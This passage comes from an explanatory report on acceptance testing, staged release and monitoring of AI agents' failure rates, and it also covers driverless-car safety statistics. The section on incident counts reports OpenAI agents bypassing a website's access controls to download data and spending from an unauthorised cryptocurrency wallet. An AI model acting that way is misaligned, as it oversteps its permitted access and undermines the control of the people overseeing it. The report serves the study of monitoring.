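4. **Inputs:** how many requests to draw, from which log, and who draws them. The developers should not see them.
5. **Grader:** who or what judges each run, who settles doubtful cases, and how to count a run that crashes.
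6. **Pass rule:** how many failures to allow and when to stop.

### A test that allows no failures

The simplest rule is to pass the system only if it completes a set number of requests without a failure. At 99% confidence, the shop's limit of 1 failure in 1,000 requests requires 4,603 requests, because a system exactly at the limit has a 1% chance of completing that many without one. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a similar test in which software that shuts down a nuclear reactor had to handle 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure.

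The user's risk is the chance that a system with a failure rate at the limit passes the test. The developer's risk is the chance that a good system fails, which is high when the test allows no failures.

| True failure probability | Compared with the limit | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Twice as bad | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | At the limit | 1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | Twice as good | 10% |
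| 1 in 10,000 | 10 times better | 63% |
| 1 in 90,000 | 90 times better | 95% |

The refund agent just meets its limit, but it would fail this test 99 times in 100. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would need a failure rate of about one-ninetieth of the shop's limit.

### Allowing a few failures

A longer test that allows some failures is fairer to the developer. Each plan in the next table has a user's risk of 1%.

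| Failures allowed | Requests | Chance that a system 10 times better than the limit passes | How much better than the limit a system must be for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 63% | 90 times |
| 1 | 6,636 | 86% | 19 times |
| 2 | 8,403 | 95% | 10 times |
| 5 | 13,105 | 99.8% | 5 times |
| 9 | 18,779 | Over 99.9% | 3.5 times |

Requests are cheap for the shop, so most of the work is judging the results. At one minute per result, checking takes 140 hours under the two-failure plan and 77 hours under the zero-failure plan.

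The shop can correct wrong payments, so it can accept a system that sometimes makes them. The regulator Littlewood and Wright describe could not license reactor protection software with a known fault, however good the statistics were.

Testers have to choose the plan in advance. If they start with the zero-failure plan, see one failure, and then extend the test to 6,636 requests, a system at the limit gets a second chance to pass, and the user's risk rises from 1% to 1.6%.

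### Stopping early

A sequential test stops as soon as the results are clear enough. In the best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, testers compare two possible failure rates for the agent, such as one in 1,000 requests, which is the limit here, and one in 10,000. Each success slightly favours the lower rate, and each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by ten.

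Suppose the testers pass the agent when its results are 100 times likelier under the better possibility, and fail it when they are 20 times likelier under the worse one. These thresholds keep the user's risk at or below 1% and the developer's risk at or below 5%. In practice, the rule works like this:

- The agent passes after 5,115 requests without a failure. Each failure adds 2,558 requests to that total.
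- The agent fails if its second failure comes within about the first 1,790 requests, its third within about 4,350, and so on.

An agent with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit would pass about 98% of the time, after an average of roughly 6,600 requests. A fixed plan that allows three failures has the same chance of passing this agent but always needs 10,042 requests. An agent with a failure rate at the limit would usually fail, and its test would last about 2,700 requests on average.

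A sequential test has no fixed maximum length, and an agent whose failure rate lies between the two rates being tested may take a long time to pass or fail. The testers also have to run the requests in random order and judge them as they go. In the reactor test, the testers found it more convenient to run the simulated emergencies in batches, one type of accident at a time. Littlewood and Wright point out that testers who do this must finish the whole set, because the first failure in a batch may not be the first in the random order.

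### How much more testing after a failure

If the reactor software failed a test, its engineers would have to repair the fault and test again. One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the original test. This would ignore the failure, even though a failure early in a test suggests that the software is poor. The proposal seems cautious because it also gives no credit for successes before the failure.

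Littlewood and Wright instead start from a uniform prior and keep all the evidence. To reach a 99% probability that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, the test needs a total of 4,602 requests if none fails, 6,635 if one fails and 8,402 if two fail. If the first failure comes on request s, the repaired version must complete another 6,635 − s requests without a failure.

They also give a stricter rule. Instead of a bound on the failure probability, it sets a target for future use, such as an 82% chance of getting through the next 1,000 requests without a failure. Meeting that target also takes 4,602 test requests if none fails, but 9,681 in total if one does.

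| First failure on request | Further clean requests if the program counts as new | Under the rule based on a bound | Under the rule based on future use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,680 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,681 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,648 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 5,079 |

Under the first rule, repeating the original test is too lenient if the failure came before request 2,033, and stricter than necessary if it came later. Under the second rule, the next test is always longer than the original. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule for safety-critical systems, partly because users can't tell from a bound on the failure probability how likely the system is to get through a period of use without failing.

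Neither rule gives credit for the repair, because the fault may have caused most of the system's failures or hardly any. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that the rules also don't account for repairs that make the system worse. This omission matters more for AI agents, because a new sentence in an agent's instructions may change how it handles every request, whereas a programmer can often confine a repair to a few lines of code.

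### The trap of resubmission

Repeating the same test also lets a mediocre system pass by luck. If developers submit ten successive versions that are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

With 69 versions, the chance is 50%. A team that edits its agent's instructions every day could reach that many versions in ten weeks without intending to cheat.

The shop should therefore record every attempt, including abandoned ones. It can also divide the 1% user's risk among the attempts, allowing 0.5% for the first, 0.25% for the second and so on. The first zero-failure test then needs 5,296 requests, and each later test needs 693 more than the one before. The chance that any version with a failure rate at or above the limit passes stays below 1%, however many versions the developers submit.

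### What an update does to earlier evidence

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a strict rule for conventional software, under which any change restarts the test unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier results. An AI agent has more parts that can change, and some belong to other companies. If a supplier replaces the model behind an unchanged product name, the shop's test results may no longer apply, without anyone there noticing. The shop should use a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one.

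| Change | Earlier test results | What may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | No longer valid | The operational profile and the checks on any separate hard-coded limit, but not the grader's error rates |
| Edited instructions, or a new tool that appears in them | No longer valid for any request that uses them | The same, with a smaller check of the grader |
| New code for one kind of request | No longer valid for that kind | Results for requests that still go through exactly the same steps |

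Suppose the shop moves voucher requests, which make up 1% of the total, to a separate program and changes nothing else. Its earlier test of 4,603 clean requests still shows, at 99% confidence, that failures on other kinds of request affect less than 0.1% of all traffic. Another 459 clean voucher requests would show, also at 99% confidence, that voucher failures affect less than 0.01% of all traffic. Together, the two tests would limit total failures to 0.11% of traffic at 98% confidence. This is slightly weaker than the original claim, which the shop could restore with a somewhat larger test.

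When the model changes, the testers have to run the new agent on every request. If it pays the same amount as the old agent on a request that people have already judged, nobody needs to judge that request again.

Reusing requests is safe only if the developers have never seen them. Suppose the refund agent makes five wrong payments in a test, and its developers add those five requests to its instructions as worked examples. The next version may pass the same test every time but still fail on almost as many new two-currency requests as before. Even a pass or fail result alone reveals something about the requests if the developers try many versions on them and keep the one that passes.

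The shop receives 10,000 new requests a day, so it can draw a fresh sample for each acceptance test. It can then give the old sample to the developers for regression testing, which checks that an update has not brought back an earlier failure. A version that fails the regression tests should not go further, but passing them is not evidence of a low failure probability.

### The statistical route in IEC 61508

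Statistical testing of software is optional under IEC 61508, but the current edition recommends it, most strongly for SIL 4. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin and Littlewood believe that engineers should routinely demonstrate that software meets its reliability target, but they know of very few cases in which engineers have done so.

An annex to the standard lists how much failure-free history existing software needs to qualify for each level. At 99% confidence, SIL 2 requires 4,600 requests without a failure, and SIL 4 requires 460,000. These amounts show that the software is at the strict end of the level's band. A tenth as many would show that it is just inside the band.

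Manufacturers use this kind of history to argue that a product is "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has records of about 100 million failure-free hours for it. Those hours support the argument only if the new use has an identical mix of inputs and someone would have noticed every past failure. Even one new input can matter, because some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and the ordinary operating history may never include that combination.

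Ladkin and Littlewood require the software to be deterministic and to keep no memory that affects later requests. A language model that picks words at random breaks the first condition, but the calculation needs only independent requests with a constant failure probability. Memory is the more serious problem. If the refund agent keeps notes about earlier customers, one bad note could cause a series of failures, so the testers could no longer treat the requests as independent.

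Voting on the forthcoming third edition closed on 13 November 2026. The IEC has revised the annex on "proven in use" with new explanations and examples, and added requirements for regression testing to the part on software. It has also clarified in the general part how the standard applies to AI, but it limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers engineers to outside guidance.

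### Standards written for AI

Much of that guidance is unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so its advice is not binding. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions.

A planned specification with the same title, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would add requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the specification's first part as a companion to existing functional safety standards rather than a replacement. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of the third part, which contains examples.

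ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) helps manufacturers argue that AI components in series-production vehicles create no unreasonable risk. ISO already plans to revise it.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test methods and continuous monitoring after release. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than on a single performance figure. In a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative similarly contrasted this approach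 with strict pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer could include a statistical test in its safety case, but it would also have to justify the limit, the test mix and the grader.

Aviation has no finished standard for machine learning. As of August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish their joint guidance, ED-324/ARP6983, in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed its own specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such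 systems with confidence.

### Should anyone claim a failure probability?

Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, sets levels for how rigorously engineers must develop a program, but they may not convert a level into a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor defend this approach, arguing that the usual statistics assume the same chance of success on every run, which is rarely true of software. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February could run from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020 without a failure and then fail the next day. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours.

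Daniels and Tudor point instead to aviation's record. In nearly 30 years under this standard and its predecessor, investigators had not attributed the loss of any passenger aircraft in service to software that failed to meet its requirements. In several accidents, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. They therefore recommend better requirements and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. Tudor's company sells a formal methods tool that they cite as evidence, but the examples they use to argue against careless statistics don't depend on it.

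Ladkin and Littlewood accept that many claims of this kind are invalid, but conclude that engineers should meet the conditions for a valid one. Ashmore adds that leaving out a program's failure probability can misdirect safety work. In his example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, while a third part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a system failure by itself. If engineers assume that the program practically never fails, the third part looks like the main danger. But if the program and its backup each fail independently once in 100 times, they fail together once in 10,000 times, so engineers should improve that pair first. Even a rough estimate would help, but Ashmore doubts that standards will ever require one, because it is not practical for every program.

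*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) shows that whether it is better to estimate a system's failure probability or the probability that it has no dangerous faults depends on how often the system will act. A reactor's protection system might receive 60 requests in 30 years. If its failure probability is 1 in 1,000 per request, it has a 94% chance of handling them all. The airliners of one type might make 3.6 million flights in total, and even a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per flight gives only a 70% chance that none of those flights has a failure. Testing can hardly establish a lower failure probability than that. But if engineers can justify a 90% probability that the software has no dangerous faults, the chance of no dangerous failure is at least 90% over any number of flights.

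Bertolino and Strigini consider such a belief plausible mainly for very simple programs, or for a few specific failures that engineers have rigorously ruled out. They would still test, because software that someone believes to be perfect may be very bad. The guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and one realistic test could have revealed it.

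Design evidence alone is a weak basis for relying on an AI agent. Engineers have no proof that a language model will follow a shop's refund rules, and the aviation record comes from software that people wrote against detailed requirements. That record is also statistical evidence from use, and AI agents have no comparable record. The objections to testing still apply, since an agent that mishandles 29 February would pass a test run in any other month. The refund shop can use an acceptance test to check its modest limit on wrong payments, and simple, carefully verified code to block the most harmful ones.

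### Current practice

The Princeton researchers recommend that organisations set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of 140 people in August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% said they already allowed some low-risk changes to go live on automated evaluation alone, and another 24% were working towards it. The combined share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

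The fall may not reflect a change across the market, because the respondents were self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, and each month's group was different. More of the August group had the final say on AI purchases, but the share also fell among respondents with that authority, from 88% to 61%. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reported a share of two thirds in an earlier wave of 157 enterprises.

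In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release reported at least one AI feature or agent that passed internal tests and then failed a customer within the past year. This is a share of organisations, not of releases, so it can be high even when each test is fairly good. A company that makes 100 releases a year, each with a 1% chance of such a failure, has a 63% chance of at least one.

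## Tracking the failure rate after release

An acceptance test can use only requests that someone has already collected. After release, the refund agent receives whatever customers send, and it handles more requests in a day than the 8,403 in the acceptance test that allows two failures. Some problems appear only then. OpenAI describes them as "unknown unknowns" that arise when models are exposed to the full range of real use.

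Each failure after release affects a customer, and somebody still has to judge the results. At one minute per payment, checking a day's 10,000 payments would take 167 hours.

Failure rates estimated from older data are a rough substitute for rates measured in real traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour in the rewritten replies with the rates in the same models' real traffic. The predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Predictions were far worse for behaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, because few of the old conversations involved such work.

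### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the shop sends a small random share of requests to the new agent and leaves the rest to the old agent or the shop's clerks. It raises the share as good results accumulate. The table shows what a version that gets 5% of payments wrong would do at each stage.

| Share of traffic | Requests a day | Time to reach 3,000 requests | Wrong payments a day from the faulty version |
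|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 30 days | 5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 3 days | 50 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 7 hours | 500 |

At 1% of traffic, this version has a 99.4% chance of making a wrong payment on its first day, so a short stage is enough to catch very bad faults. By the rule of three, confirming that the failure rate is within the shop's limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 requests without a failure, which takes a month at 1% of traffic. The shop could instead spend a few days at 1% and then move to 10%, where 3,000 requests take three days.

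The shop must choose the share at random. If the new agent receives only domestic orders, the shop will learn nothing about how it handles two currencies. Running the old and new versions at the same time also makes the comparison fairer, since a change in what customers request affects both. The shop should assign each customer to one version, so that nobody gets two different answers about the same parcel.

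### Noticing a change

Suppose an update doubles the agent's failure probability, and wrong payments rise from an average of 10 a day to 20. Daily counts vary by chance, so the shop needs a rule for telling a real rise from a bad day. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, compares each day's count with a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations above the normal average. For rare, independent failures, the standard deviation is the square root of the average. The limit is 10 + 3√10 ≈ 19.5, so the shop investigates whenever it counts 20 or more.

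If the agent has not changed, a count that high occurs about once every 290 days. After the doubling, it occurs on 53% of days, so the alarm comes after about two days on average.

This works only if the shop sees every wrong payment. If clerks review a random 1% of requests, they find about three wrong payments per month before the update and six per month after it. A monthly chart with the same kind of limit would take six and a half months on average to raise the alarm.

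A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses instead of judging each month separately:

1. Start a running total at 0.
2. Add 1 as soon as the clerks find a wrong payment.
3. The rest of the time, lower the total steadily by a fixed allowance per day, but never below 0.
4. Investigate when the total reaches a chosen alarm level.

To detect a rise from a to b failures a day, the best allowance is

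(b − a) / ln(b / a)

With 1% of requests under review, a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, so the allowance is 0.144. The total stays near 0 before the update, when the clerks find fewer wrong payments than the allowance on average, and climbs afterwards, when they find more. When the total is updated continuously, each alarm level in the next table gives about one false alarm every seven years.

| Share of requests reviewed | Review time a day | Alarm level | Average time to detect the doubling |
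|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 167 hours | 12.6 | 2 days |
| 10% | 17 hours | 9.3 | 15 days |
| 1% | 1.7 hours | 6.0 | 88 days |

At the lowest level of review, the agent would make about 880 extra wrong payments before the alarm. Some of the CUSUM's improvement over the monthly chart comes from allowing more false alarms, since the monthly chart gives one only about every 22 years. If the CUSUM were set to give false alarms that rarely, it would take about four months to raise the alarm.

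### Choosing which requests to review

Clerks find more errors per hour if they review only the payments that customers complain about or that an automatic monitor flags. But the shop can't calculate a failure rate from those payments. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that its monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. The number of flags can also rise because the monitor has become more sensitive, even if the agent hasn't changed.

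The shop can instead use importance sampling, which gives risky requests a higher chance of review but gives every request some chance. Each failure found then counts as one divided by its chance of review. Suppose the clerks can review 100 requests a day and suspect that two-currency orders are risky, so they review 50 of the 100 two-currency requests and 50 of the other 9,900. A wrong payment counts as 2 if it is in the two-currency group and as 198 if it is among the rest. The clerks find about five wrong payments a day, all in the two-currency group, which gives the correct estimate of ten.

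If the update doubles the errors on two-currency requests, a CUSUM on this group detects the change in about four days instead of 88, for the same amount of work. But if it causes new errors on voucher requests, the clerks will find them half as often as they would with a plain 1% sample.

Software can help choose the requests. According to OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, the company's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful data for safety evaluation. The shop could use a tool like this to find failures, but to estimate the failure rate it would also have to record each request's chance of being selected.

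### When the requests or the model change

Failures may rise because customers' requests change, for example if more customers send two-currency requests. The shop can watch for this without judging any payments. If the share of such requests grew from 1% to 3%, their daily number would rise from about 100 to 300, while chance moves it by only about 10. But this check covers only the features that the log records.

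The supplier may also change the model without telling the shop. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* recommends repeating tests regularly to detect "silent degradation". For example, the shop could run the same 200 two-currency requests every night. The agent would normally get about 20 wrong, and about 40 if its failure probability doubled. An alarm set to go off at 33 errors would catch the doubling on the first night about nine times in ten and give a false alarm about once a year.

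The nightly requests never change, so a jump in errors points to a change in the agent or its tools, not in what customers ask for. The nightly test would miss a new fault that affects only the kinds of requests the set omits.

### Failures that nobody reports

Complaints arrive quickly and cost the shop nothing to collect, but they reveal only some of the failures. The shop can estimate what share by checking how many of the errors found in its random review also led to complaints.

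Suppose that over 100 days customers report 400 wrong payments. In the same period, clerks review a random 1% of requests and find ten wrong payments, four of which customers had reported. This suggests that customers report about 40% of wrong payments, so the true total is about 400 / 0.4 = 1,000. Because the review found only ten, the 95% interval is wide, from about 540 to 3,300.

If customers report a constant share of errors, a doubling of errors would raise complaints from four to eight a day, and a CUSUM chart would detect the increase in about five days. But if a new fault only overpaid customers, complaints might not rise.

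Users may also reveal a failure without reporting it. In January 2026, OpenAI described a method in which a reasoning model checks users' reactions for subtle signs that a reply didn't help, including when the users hadn't noticed anything wrong.

### Incident counts without a count of uses

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it.

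These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. Nineteen cases would be about 1 in 53,000 runs if the agents completed a million runs in that period, and about 1 in 53 million if they completed a billion.

The timing of the cases is also hard to interpret. Most occurred in May or June, which could be because the agents behaved worse then, OpenAI ran more of them, or it searched those months more thoroughly. Forlini reports that OpenAI learned of three of the four newest cases, all from June, only in August or September. Anyone who counted June's incidents in July would have missed them, and the counts for recent months may also be incomplete.

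OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which could increase the number of known cases even if its agents improve. It has also blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, which could reduce the number without making the agents more reliable. The count also depends on what the company chooses to publish. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for when and how to share such incidents.

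The same problem affects self-driving cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* identified 89 crashes of Waymo vehicles, 50 of Cruise vehicles and 10 of Zoox vehicles that were serious enough for a police report. It could give a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies' mileage was not available. The lower counts for Cruise and Zoox therefore don't show that their cars were safer.

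### How many miles driverless cars need

Driverless cars are a well-documented case of tracking an AI system's failure rate in use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

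Answering other questions would take much more driving. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement.

The safer a fleet is, the fewer miles it needs to drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, it would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allows up to two deaths in 578 million miles.

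Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release through test driving alone. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. They also warned that the human benchmark changes over time, since the US death rate had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its published rates and percentages imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

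| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. If the figure for human drivers is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

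Earlier comparisons also favored Waymo. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of about 56 million miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The trend may reflect better software, but chance and Waymo's expansion into new areas could also contribute.

The size of the reduction depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

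### Building the human benchmark

The expected numbers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between parts of a city.

A fleet's crash rate and the rate for human drivers must use the same unit. In the United States in 2022, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Using 1.9 instead would mean that a fleet as safe as human drivers looked almost twice as dangerous.

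Many crashes also go unreported. Waymo assumes that police never learn of 32% of human drivers' injury crashes and raises the benchmark to compensate. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, down from 82%. Waymo makes no such correction to the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

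### Objections and replies

Waymo produces these comparisons itself but publishes the data so that others can check them. The independent IIHS study found 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

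Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The IIHS researchers had to judge which of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough for a police report, and they selected 22%. But even if they had missed half of Waymo's crashes of that severity, its rate would still be 37% below the rate for human drivers.

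Another objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to get hurt. The Verge Today quotes Waymo's reply that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car. Waymo's airbags also deploy when the car is empty, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

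The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars with fewer safety features. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance data partly address the problem by allowing a comparison with newer cars. In a study of 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent car models with human drivers, and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars.

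The narrow range of driving conditions is a more lasting limit. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its current cities have little snow, and that it can't adjust for the time of day because it lacks hourly data on human driving. As with the refund agent, the evidence applies to one operational profile, so a move to snowy cities or freeways would need new evidence.

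### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that target applies only to miles without a death. One death would raise it to 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The target also uses the death rate for all US roads and vehicles, which may not suit a fleet on city streets.

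Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. It reports deaths only in a combined count with serious injuries.

The fall in serious injuries is indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too, if the two usually change together. Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation covered only crashes that people caused, so it can't be used to find new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

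### One fault in every car

Every car in a driverless fleet may run the same software, so a single fault can affect them all, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. In June 2024, Waymo recalled the software in all 672 of its driverless cars after one of them hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. The software had rated the pole as an object that would do little damage.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023, after one of them hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her while trying to pull over. Cruise estimated that, without a correction, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A small fleet might never encounter a fault this rare, but at that rate it would cause about 3 to 27 crashes over Waymo's current mileage.

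When cars share software, one correction repairs all of them. But sharing software also makes the usual confidence intervals less reliable, because they assume that crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate. A faulty update could cause many similar crashes within days, and no one could predict them from the miles driven on earlier versions.

### Reliability growth and frequent replacement

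Engineers use reliability growth models to track a system that improves as they repair its faults. A common version assumes that the total number of failures after n requests is

N(n) = c · n^b

where c and b come from the data, and b is below 1 if the system is improving. The current failure probability is b · N(n) / n.

Suppose the shop corrects the refund agent's instructions after each wrong payment, and counts 10 wrong payments in the first 10,000 requests and 40 in the first 100,000. These numbers give b = 0.6 and a current failure probability of 0.6 × 40 / 100,000, or about 1 in 4,200. If the trend continues, the total will reach 160 after a million requests, and the failure probability will be about 1 in 10,000.

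The forecast assumes that the shop keeps improving the same agent. If the shop switches to a new model after 100,000 requests, corrections that suited the old model may not help the new one, and the curve has to start again from an unknown failure rate. At 10,000 requests a day, a shop that changes models every four months handles about 1.2 million requests with each model.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases to get a longer record, so its results describe an average over versions. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Strigini notes that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. At Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week, under four weeks of driving without a serious-injury crash could be enough to show that a single release's rate of such crashes is below the human benchmark.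 To reach 275 million miles without a death, the release would have to stay on the road unchanged for about 69 weeks.
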